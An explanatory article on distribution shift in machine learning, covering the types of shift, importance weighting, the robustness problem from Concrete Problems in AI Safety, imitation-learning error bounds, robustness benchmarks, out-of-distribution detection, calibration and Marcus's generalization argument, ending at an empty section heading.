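# Distributional shift: from dataset shift in machine learning to a named AI safety problem

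## Definitions and theory: what can shift, and the safety problem named in 2016

Distribution shift, also called dataset shift or distributional shift, is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays may be trained on images from one hospital's scanner and then used on images from another's, or spammers may change their methods after a spam filter is trained. Test scores usually don't reveal the problem, because developers tend to compute them on examples held back from the same collection as the training data. Such scores help predict performance on similar data, but not much else. Statisticians have studied the problem for decades. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to AI safety as a named problem, listing it last of five research problems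 about accidents, defined as harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend.

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the correct answer for it. The training distribution gives the probability of each pair of x and y in the training data, and the deployment distribution gives the probability of each pair where people use the system. The probability of a pair equals both p(x) · p(y|x) and p(y) · p(x|y), where the bar means "given". Each standard kind of shift corresponds to a change in one factor between training and deployment while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

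In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the right answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. (Statisticians call an input variable a "covariate".) For example, a camera system trained mostly on daytime photographs and then run around the clock will see far more dark images, but what counts as a pedestrian doesn't change. In label shift, the distribution of answers, p(y), changes, while the inputs that go with each answer, p(x|y), stay the same. Flu, for instance, becomes more common in January, but its symptoms don't change. In concept drift, the relation p(y|x) itself changes, often over time. For example, readers who welcomed a newsletter last year now report it as spam, even though its text is the same.

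These definitions overlap. When flu becomes more common, a given cough becomes better evidence of flu, so label shift also changes p(y|x), and anyone looking only at p(y|x) would mistake it for concept drift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) distinguished the types of shift by the direction of causation. They reserved covariate shift for problems in which the inputs determine the answer, such as fraud detection, where the cardholder's behavior determines whether a transaction is fraudulent. They reserved label shift, which they called prior probability shift, for problems in which the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. They set aside cases in which both factors change at once as rarer and, for the time being, "impossible to solve".

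Hidetoshi Shimodaira had named covariate shift in 2000, and the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* had named the whole field, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues still complained in their paper that "each author has chosen a different name", such as changing environments, fracture points or contrast mining. Some authors also used one name for opposite things. The usual definition of covariate shift requires p(y|x) to stay the same, but the paper also lists a definition, co-written by one of its own authors, Nitesh Chawla, that requires p(y|x) to change.

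### Importance weighting

Covariate shift can do harm even though the right answer to each input stays the same. A system that had learned every right answer would keep giving them, but models learn unevenly. With limited capacity and data, a model fits best where the training data were dense, and its average score hides how well it does elsewhere.

Suppose 90% of the training images show day scenes and 10% show night scenes, and the trained system gets 2% of day images and 20% of night images wrong. On test images in the same proportions, its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If a customer then uses it on equal numbers of day and night images, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. This is nearly three times the test figure, even though the error rate on each kind of image has not changed.

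Developers who know the new proportions can work out the 11% without labeling any new images. They weight each old example by the ratio p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p\* is the deployment distribution and p₀ is the training distribution. Day images get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and night images get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20%, which comes to 1% + 10% = 11%. Developers can also use these weights in training, because minimizing the weighted error fits the model to deployment conditions.

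Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, because a small number of night images now carries half of the total weight. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 examples, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,780, so the examples count as about 360. If night scenes made up only 1% of the training images, each would need a weight of 50, and the 1,000 examples would count as about 40. With no night images, the weight is 0.5 divided by zero and the method fails, since reweighting daytime photographs yields no information about the dark. Amodei and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close together. The method is therefore least reliable when the shift is large, which is when a safety tool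 is most needed. Day and night are also an easy case, because the images of each kind can be counted. For raw images, developers must first model both probability distributions over many thousands of pixels.

Label shift causes harm by changing the base rate. For example, if a medical test correctly identifies 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, half of its positive results are correct when 10% of patients have the disease. When only 1% have it, about 8% of positive results are correct, because 1,000 patients produce 9 true positives and 99 false ones.

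### Robustness to distributional change

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, titled the seventh section of their paper "Robustness to Distributional Change". Their running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. It has learned that harsh chemicals work well on factory floors, and it does a lot of harm when it uses them in an office. The office may also contain pets, which the robot has never encountered and tries to wash with soap.

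"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses less on a system's mistakes than on its confidence in them. Some of its authors had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings get noisy speech wrong while reporting high confidence. A medical classifier with the same fault would not flag the case for a doctor, and an agent controlling a power grid might overload it after confidently misreading one region as short of power. The paper therefore calls for systems that often perform well on a new distribution and can detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act conservatively or ask a person. A system can meet the second requirement while being useless at its task, provided that it reports its poor performance. Researchers now pursue that requirement through out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the flagging of inputs unlike the training data, and calibration, the match between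 stated confidence and actual accuracy.

Both demands would be far easier to meet with plenty of labeled examples from deployment. Amodei and colleagues supposed that developers have many labels during training and few or none afterwards, so they distrusted the covariate shift assumption, on which importance weighting depends. The assumption concerns p(y|x), which developers can't check with unlabeled data because those data contain only x. Suppose the spam filter's mail this year matches last year's in every measurable respect. Readers may still want the newsletters, or they may have come to hate them, and a developer can't tell which from unlabeled mail. Amodei and colleagues called the assumption "very strong" and untestable, and considered its untestability the more serious problem for safety because a system that depends on it can fail silently.

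Someone who assumes label shift instead can check that assumption. With the medical test above, 10% of results will be positive if nobody is sick, 90% if everybody is, and otherwise somewhere in between. If a new clinic gets 5% positives, no change in prevalence can explain it, so the test must be behaving differently there. (If the clinic gets 10.8%, the prevalence is 1%, so one can estimate the new base rate without any confirmed diagnoses.) Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that models of how answers generate inputs have this advantage, but added that such models are more fragile than ordinary classifiers when the modeler has chosen the wrong form for them.

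All of these methods assume a well-specified model family, meaning one that contains the true model. Very expressive families, such as large neural networks, reduce this problem but don't remove it, because finite data only allows learning models up to a certain complexity, and the true model may be more complex. The paper therefore considered methods that assume less. For example, econometricians can fit a linear relation between x and y while assuming nothing about the noise except that it averages zero at every x, and the coefficients they recover stay correct even if p(x) changes.

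A more ambitious approach, unsupervised risk estimation, estimates a model's error rate from unlabeled data. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are equally accurate, do better than chance, and make their mistakes independently. If they agree on 82% of new inputs, each must be right 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. Two classifiers trained on the same daytime photographs will tend to fail on the same dark ones, which would raise their agreement and lead a developer to overestimate their accuracy.

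*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggested a more engineering-based approach, training on many distributions at once in the hope that a model that handles all of them will handle the next. One of its authors had found that this worked for speech recognition. The paper still called for developers to stress-test such a model on data substantially unlike anything in its training sets, and to plan for what a system should do when it detects a situation it may not handle well. The natural choice is to ask a person, but there may be no time, and with a complicated output it may be unclear what to ask. An agent can sometimes do better by gathering information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker it cannot make out. The paper's authors knew of almost no work on this in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

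"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also warns about safety checks that rely on machine learning. Engineers often use one learned system to check another. For example, a robot may be allowed to move only if its vision system reports that the route is clear. If real conditions differ enough from the vision system's training data, that check may fail "silently and unpredictably". A designer who responds to distributional shift by adding a learned safety check has added a second component with the same weakness, and it may well fail in the same conditions as the first.

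A year later, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) illustrated eight safety problems with small worlds that researchers could run, on grids of at most ten by ten cells. For distributional shift, they cited the 2009 book. In their lava world, the agent must get past a lake of lava to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses one point for each step. Agents always train on the same map, and on the test map the bridge over the lava is one cell away from its training position. After a million training steps, Rainbow and A2C, two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the test map, where a good run earns about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

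Leike and colleagues classed shift as a robustness problem rather than a specification problem, because the reward measures what the designers want but the agent fails to earn it. Specification seemed more urgent to them. Robustness problems tend to correct themselves, since a more robust agent collects more reward, whereas maximizing a faulty reward function does not correct it. This argument holds for an agent that is still learning, but not for the agent in the lava world, which has finished training by the time the bridge moves. The robustness category also combines agents that lose their skill with agents that keep it and pursue a goal nobody intended. Later writers named the second case goal misgeneralization.

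Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented the same worlds as text to four language models from 2025, without telling them the objective. The lava world was the hardest of the four robustness tasks, with average scores from −54.7 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to −6.5 for its version that reasons at length before acting. These scores probably don't measure distributional shift, because the models had not trained on the original map. In the failure that Çağatan and Zhao analyzed, GPT-5-mini misjudged whether it was in line with the gap. When they trained smaller models on the task by reinforcement learning, every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned it, and validation scores kept pace with training scores.

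### Learners that cause their own shift

In the lava world, the experimenter causes the shift by moving the bridge. The shifts are also imposed from outside in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which divides a reinforcement-learning problem into five components and alters them one at a time while the agent is learning. But a system that acts also influences what it sees next, so its own mistakes can lead it into situations outside its training distribution even if the world itself does not change.

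The clearest case is imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, treats the record as ordinary labeled data, with the situation as input and the expert's action as the right answer. The program is trained on situations the expert got into, but in deployment it faces situations that its own actions lead to. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error from this mismatch can grow with the square of the task's length.

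Suppose a task lasts T steps, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would have reached. Until its first mistake, the learner is exactly where the expert would be. Suppose also that it never recovers from that mistake, so that step and every later one are lost. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most tε, so the expected number of lost steps is at most ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5. A learner that recovers at once loses only the steps on which it errs, an expected Tε = 0.1. Both learners have the same error rate on the expert's data, but one loses about fifty times as much as the other. If the task doubles to 200 steps, the loss with recovery also doubles, while the loss without it roughly quadruples, to about 20.

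The general bound is T²ε, which gives 10 here rather than 5, because ε only has to be the average error rate over the steps. If all the mistakes fall on the first step, the learner errs there with probability 0.1 and then loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, for dataset aggregation. First the program learns from the expert's demonstrations in the usual way. Then it runs under its own control, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new version of the program learns from the old and new data combined, and the cycle repeats. The training data therefore come to include situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The resulting bound on the extra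 loss is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on situations that the learner itself reaches and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert can recover quickly, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T, but if a single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

They tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. With plain behavior cloning, more laps of human driving didn't improve the results, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back to the middle of the road. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its record contained no examples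 of what to do right next to one.

DAgger needs an expert on call and lets a half-trained controller drive, which is fine in a game but much less so on a road, so it matters whether cloning alone can do better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that part of the quadratic growth came from the analysis and the choice of training loss rather than from cloning itself. The calculation above still holds for a given ε, but they argued that ε can shrink as demonstrations get longer, because a longer demonstration contains more of the expert's decisions to learn from. They trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the model family contains the expert's policy,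 and that the same parameters serve at every step. Under these assumptions, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the run is. A departure can ruin at most the whole run, so the expected loss grows with T rather than T².

The proof avoids the penalty for changing distributions by analyzing whole runs. The chance of a disagreement during a run is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Foster and colleagues showed that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in every case. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, with rewards scaled for length, did not grow with the horizon. The results for text generation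 were less clear.

The result depends heavily on these conditions. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². If each step has its own parameters, the quadratic loss returns and DAgger helps. The assumption that the model family contains the expert is the one most likely to fail in practice. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies that case and finds, as earlier work did, that offline imitation suffers from covariate shift between the expert's situations and the learner's, and that interaction allows the learner to recover from its mistakes. The racing kart may be an example. Its controller, a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, could hardly have reproduced a human driver however many laps it copied.

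Offline reinforcement learning has no expert to imitate, but it faces a form of the same problem. The program gets a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards, and has to find a better way of acting than the one that produced the log. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in situation s, by fitting it to the reward received plus the highest Q available in the next situation. That maximum is taken over all actions, including those that nobody in the log ever tried, for which Q is a guess. Some guesses are too high and others too low, and taking the maximum favors those that are too high. Suppose that ten untried actions are all worth 0 and that the guesses are spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The highest of the ten guesses will be about 0.8 on average. The fitting procedure carries this overestimate back to the previous situation, and from there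 to earlier ones. An agent that could act would try the action, receive nothing and correct the estimate. A fixed log provides no such correction, so the finished policy favors actions that the data do not cover. Designers therefore penalize or forbid such actions, which keeps the program close to the behavior it was supposed to improve on.

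## Benchmark tests: how classifiers fail on shifted data, and whether they notice

Developers can use the theory of distribution shift to work out which changes they can correct for, but not how much accuracy a particular classifier will lose. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups built public test sets to measure that loss. Three of the best known are for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each contains images that differ from ImageNet's photographs in some known way.

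### Four benchmarks and their first scores

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each applied at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on these corruptions. A classifier's score on fog, for example, is the sum of its error rates at the five severities divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

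ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7, meaning that its error rate on damaged photographs was on average about 23% lower than AlexNet's. On clean photographs it was 45% lower, at 23.9% compared with 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how far each network's error rose above its own clean error, because a low corruption error may only reflect better general accuracy. If fog raised AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 60%, the ratio of 75% would make ResNet-50 look more robust, but both networks' errors would have risen by about 36 percentage points. On the relative measure, the ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet.

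*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. A network trained on ImageNet has seen few such images, because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs. ResNet-50 got 7.9% of ordinary photographs in those classes wrong and 63.9% of the renditions. Pretraining on ten times as much labeled data hardly helped (62.8%), while training on heavily distorted copies of the photographs reduced the error to 53.2%. Distortions did little against another shift in the same paper, where classifiers trained to sort North American storefronts by type of business made about twice as many errors on storefronts in France, whichever distortions the researchers used.

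Photographs of chairs usually show them upright and in a room where one would expect a chair. To build *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers photograph objects in their own homes with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. The dataset has 50,000 images and no training set, and its terms forbid adjusting a model on it. The performance of leading classifiers dropped 40–45% on the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. Some of this drop came from the surrounding scene, since Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, recovered around 10–15% of the loss by showing the networks only the object. Borji also found that many of the images were hard for people to recognize, so the gap between networks and human vision is probably smaller than the ObjectNet results imply.

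*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that people had already met in practice, and divides each into domains, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras or countries. In some datasets, the test domains are new to the classifier. In others, the domains are the same but their proportions change, as with the day and night images above, and the score is usually the accuracy on the worst domain. One classifier of land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although it had trained on images from both.

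The tumor dataset in WILDS tests classifiers on new domains. A classifier trains on small patches of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals and must then classify patches from two others, where random guessing would score 50%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun of this test with the standard training method. Accuracy was 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

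Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets on which the shift substantially lowered performance. They left out several on which it didn't, including object recognition for driving in different places and sentiment classification of product reviews from different years. WILDS therefore gives a good idea of how much a shift can lower performance, but not of how often shifts do so.

Models trained on far larger collections, such as OpenAI's CLIP in 2021, have since improved greatly on these first scores in several of the tests, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 91.1% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 79.0% on ObjectNet for a model with 7 billion parameters. It is less clear that such models are handling a shift. Hendrycks and colleagues had discounted the good ImageNet-R results of a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images, because Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has many drawings.

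### Detectors of AI-written text

Larger training collections have not removed the problem everywhere. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell machine-written text from human writing. On the benchmark it was trained on, this plain detector generally matched or beat earlier specialized detectors. Shen and colleagues then tested each detector on the other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts each detector caught with its cutoff set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

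| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten mixed domains) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five mixed domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

The detector that was nearly perfect on peer reviews caught 3.4% of the machine text in MAGE, where flagging texts at random would have caught 1%. The loss also depends on which dataset the detector is trained on and which it is tested on. Training on MIRAGE and testing on IntelLabs works well (89.1%), but the reverse doesn't (26.2%), so no single measure of how different two datasets are could predict the loss.

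Both the topics and the text generators change between these benchmarks. To isolate the effect of topic, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested them on the tenth, with the same generators throughout. The detectors caught 58.8% on average. Adding more benchmarks to the training data didn't close the gap. Combining the original detector with a copy adapted on ten labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the figure to 69.0%. But on HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers, the MAGE detector caught 89.6%, more than on its own benchmark.

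### Shortcuts and underspecification

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributed many such failures to shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. In the standard example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), an image recognizer identifies cows in a pasture but can miss them on a beach. The paper's main experiment tested classifiers on images from wildlife cameras, and they made many more errors at locations absent from the training data.

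D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) offered a different explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Several models often fit the training data equally well, and ordinary test scores don't show which one will work on other kinds of data. They trained dozens of copies of the same network that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some ImageNet-C corruptions. Networks that read retinal scans also diverged when the scans came from an unfamiliar type of camera.

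The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different things. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass. A network that has learned the shape of a cow and a network that has learned to detect grass will both classify the held-out photographs correctly. If training always produces the grass network, every copy will miss a cow on a beach and report cows in empty meadows. A developer can find the fault by removing the grass from test photographs, but must change the training data or method to fix it. If training produces each kind of network about half the time, the copies will disagree about the cow on the beach. The developer can then keep the copies that recognize it, but must test on beach photographs to identify them. One network's score on a shifted benchmark may therefore be partly due to a lucky random seed.

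In both cases, a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle a shift that the benchmark leaves out. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not adequately prepare it for other types. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. A developer who extends a score to a new shift has to assume that the new shift resembles one already tested, and the benchmark can't test that assumption.

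### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can list every shift in advance, so the other requirement in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that a system detect when it is performing badly, is very important. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a very simple way to meet it.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a network gives an image the logits 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding. The largest, 94%, is the maximum softmax probability. A less familiar image might get logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for which the maximum is only 51%. The developer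 picks a cutoff, perhaps 70%, and the system flags any image whose maximum is below it. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that correctly classified images tended to have higher maxima than both misclassified and out-of-distribution ones. The method needs no extra training, and it was still competitive in 2025.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, as the cutoff varies. The area equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. If a detector treats low confidence as suspicious, and three familiar images have confidences of 95%, 90% and 60% while two unfamiliar ones have 80% and 50%, then the unfamiliar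 image has the lower confidence in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC averages over all cutoffs, including many that nobody would use. Shen and colleagues' MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.92 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of machine-written texts at a 1% false alarm rate. Performance at a realistic cutoff matters more in safety work. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed anomaly detection under monitoring, one of their four main research areas. They compared future AI systems to nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators rely on early warnings of hazards. They asked for detectors that catch most anomalies with few false alarms, because operators learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off.

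Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object in principle to using an ordinary classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's probabilities express which of its known classes fits an input best, not whether the input comes from another distribution. An airplane may share the features a network uses to tell cats from dogs, and the network will then call it a cat with high confidence. A network's confidence is also low on ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, even though such photographs are familiar. In the paper's tests, the AUROC for separating these photographs from images outside ImageNet's classes was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, cutoffs that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

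Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. These fail when the network never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a distance-based detector scored 0.537. To find out how much better any such detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector has no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from the largest model they tested, the classifier's error was more than 5% on a hard test set, and the best practical detectors did worse.

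The usual repairs also have problems. One is to train the network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of foreign images. This improved the detection of most new classes, but accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%, so progress on one of the two demands of 2016 set back the other. Another is to add an "anything else" class. When Li and colleagues trained this class on cups and skyscrapers, the network classified bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters, which resembled porcupines, one of its familiar classes. A third is to model the probability of the training data, p(x), which seems more principled, but the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio of p(x|foreign) to p(x), which can't be calculated from p(x) alone.

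Two papers from 2026 discuss the objection and accept it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* favors judging a model's uncertainty by selective classification, in which the model may decline to answer and researchers grade only the answers it gives. This is closer to what Amodei and colleagues wanted, since a system that is right about an unfamiliar input has no need to raise an alarm. But it doesn't solve the problem of a model that confidently labels an airplane a cat, because the model will still answer, and any answer it can give is wrong.

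Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, adds that some bad scores come from faulty tests. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar class was in its training data. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained, the score rose to 0.911. But an audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets flagged only one, which is hard in any case, so this fault is unlikely to explain much of what Li and colleagues found.

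Developers also can't assume that a more accurate classifier will be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, and found that ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict how well unfamiliar inputs were detected.

### Calibration under shift

A system that fails to detect an unfamiliar input can still be safe to use if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. To measure how closely the two match, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If a group's average confidence is 80% and 60% of its answers are correct, its gap is 20 percentage points.

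Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the cat example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 94% to 74%. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested how well such corrections work when the data shifts. They tuned each method on ordinary data, then applied it to increasingly shifted data, including images damaged in the same ways as ImageNet-C's, with rising severity. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary data, but its calibration grew steadily worse as the shift increased. Every other method deteriorated too, though ensembles, which average the probabilities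 of several separately trained networks, generally held up best. Underspecification may be part of the reason. Networks that agree on ordinary images can disagree on damaged ones, which makes their average less confident where confidence should fall.

Shen and colleagues' text detectors are an extreme case of the same failure. On domains absent from their training, 99.4% of their predictions were near-certain, meaning within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and only 69% of these were right. They classified 60.4% of the human-written texts as machine-written with near certainty, so a teacher who acted only on near-certain predictions would still have accused most of the honest students.

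Language models that answer questions show milder versions of the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems to give better confidence estimates. The improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, but calibration there was still imperfect. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026) took a version of Llama 3 tuned on easy science questions, tested it on three other question sets, and reports that its method kept calibration effective on them.

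*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on questions in one group of languages and tested them in another. Confidence taken directly from the probabilities of the model's words had a calibration error of 14 percentage points, which the paper's method reduced to 8. A variant that relied on those word probabilities did well on ordinary data, but it did worse than no correction when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

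## Do neural networks generalize beyond their training data? Gary Marcus's claim and the effect of scale

The benchmarks above measure how much accuracy particular networks lose on shifted data. Two decades earlier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the more general claim that the popular neural networks of the time could not extend certain rules beyond their training data, however much data they received. He has since applied this claim to language models, and it is still central to the dispute over how far they generalize.

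### A network that could copy only even numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) described each input as a list of features with two possible values, such as animate and not animate. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred in the training data, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise. Anyone with the training data can therefore determine whether an input lies inside the training space before testing the network on it.

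Marcus trained a small network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary strings. It learned the task when trained on all 1,024 possible strings. Marcus then trained it on even numbers only, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd ones. Given 1111111111, it output 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units and layers made no difference. In informal tests with five-digit strings, people who had seen only even numbers consistently expected an exact copy.

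The failure follows from back-propagation, the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts every connection weight a little after each example. For a connection from unit a to output unit j, the rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of j × activation of a

The last input digit was always 0 in training, so its unit's activation and the product were also 0, and the weights leading out of that unit kept their random starting values. Separately, each output unit's error signal depends only on its own target and activation, so the weights into the tenth output unit get no benefit from the other nine having learned to copy. The tenth unit's target was 0 in every example, so it learned to output 0. Marcus called this a perfectly reasonable induction from the data, but not the one people make.

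More examples of the same kind don't help. If each word has its own unit, a network that has learned "an X is an X" for 999 words will still fail on the thousandth. Earlier training on a different task didn't help either. Marcus trained the copying network on all ten digits, then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It failed to reverse odd numbers, even though the last digit had taken both values during the earlier training. So an input can be familiar from one task and still lie outside the training space of another.

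Marcus limited the result to networks that adjust each weight independently, and to rules that give every new input its own new output, as copying does. He left open how well such networks generalize inside the training space, and allowed that other designs could avoid the limit.

### Shared weights and learned copying

Later designs avoided this limitation. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying the first item also applies to the tenth. Its attention mechanism can also copy content from an earlier position.

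Marcus had considered a simple version of this idea in 1998, in which a single unit moves along the string and passes on one digit at a time. It can copy any string, but Marcus regarded it as in effect a symbolic program, because it carries out the instruction "copy this digit" whatever the digit is. Whether it counts as symbolic mattered to the paper, which argued that human thought requires symbols and rules, but matters much less to a developer who wants to know whether a network will work on new inputs.

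Language models also rarely receive a new feature value as input. They divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and they can spell an invented word such as "blicket" with familiar pieces. Marcus had doubted that this kind of solution would work in general, because he expected realistic new items to often contain untrained features, but new text seldom does. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported an exception that fits his 1998 analysis well. In *SolidGoldMagikarp*, they identified tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, including a Reddit username, that had probably occurred very rarely in training. When asked to repeat one of these tokens, the models often produced an unrelated word.

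Lake and Baroni (2023) tested a harder kind of generalization in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages, in which some words stood for colored circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could not memorize them. In a new language, it inferred the meanings from 14 examples and answered correctly a little over 80% of the time, about as often as people did. But on other benchmarks it failed completely when the right answer was longer than any in its training data, so some limits of this kind remained even though weight sharing had removed the one Marcus proved.

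### From the training space to distribution shift

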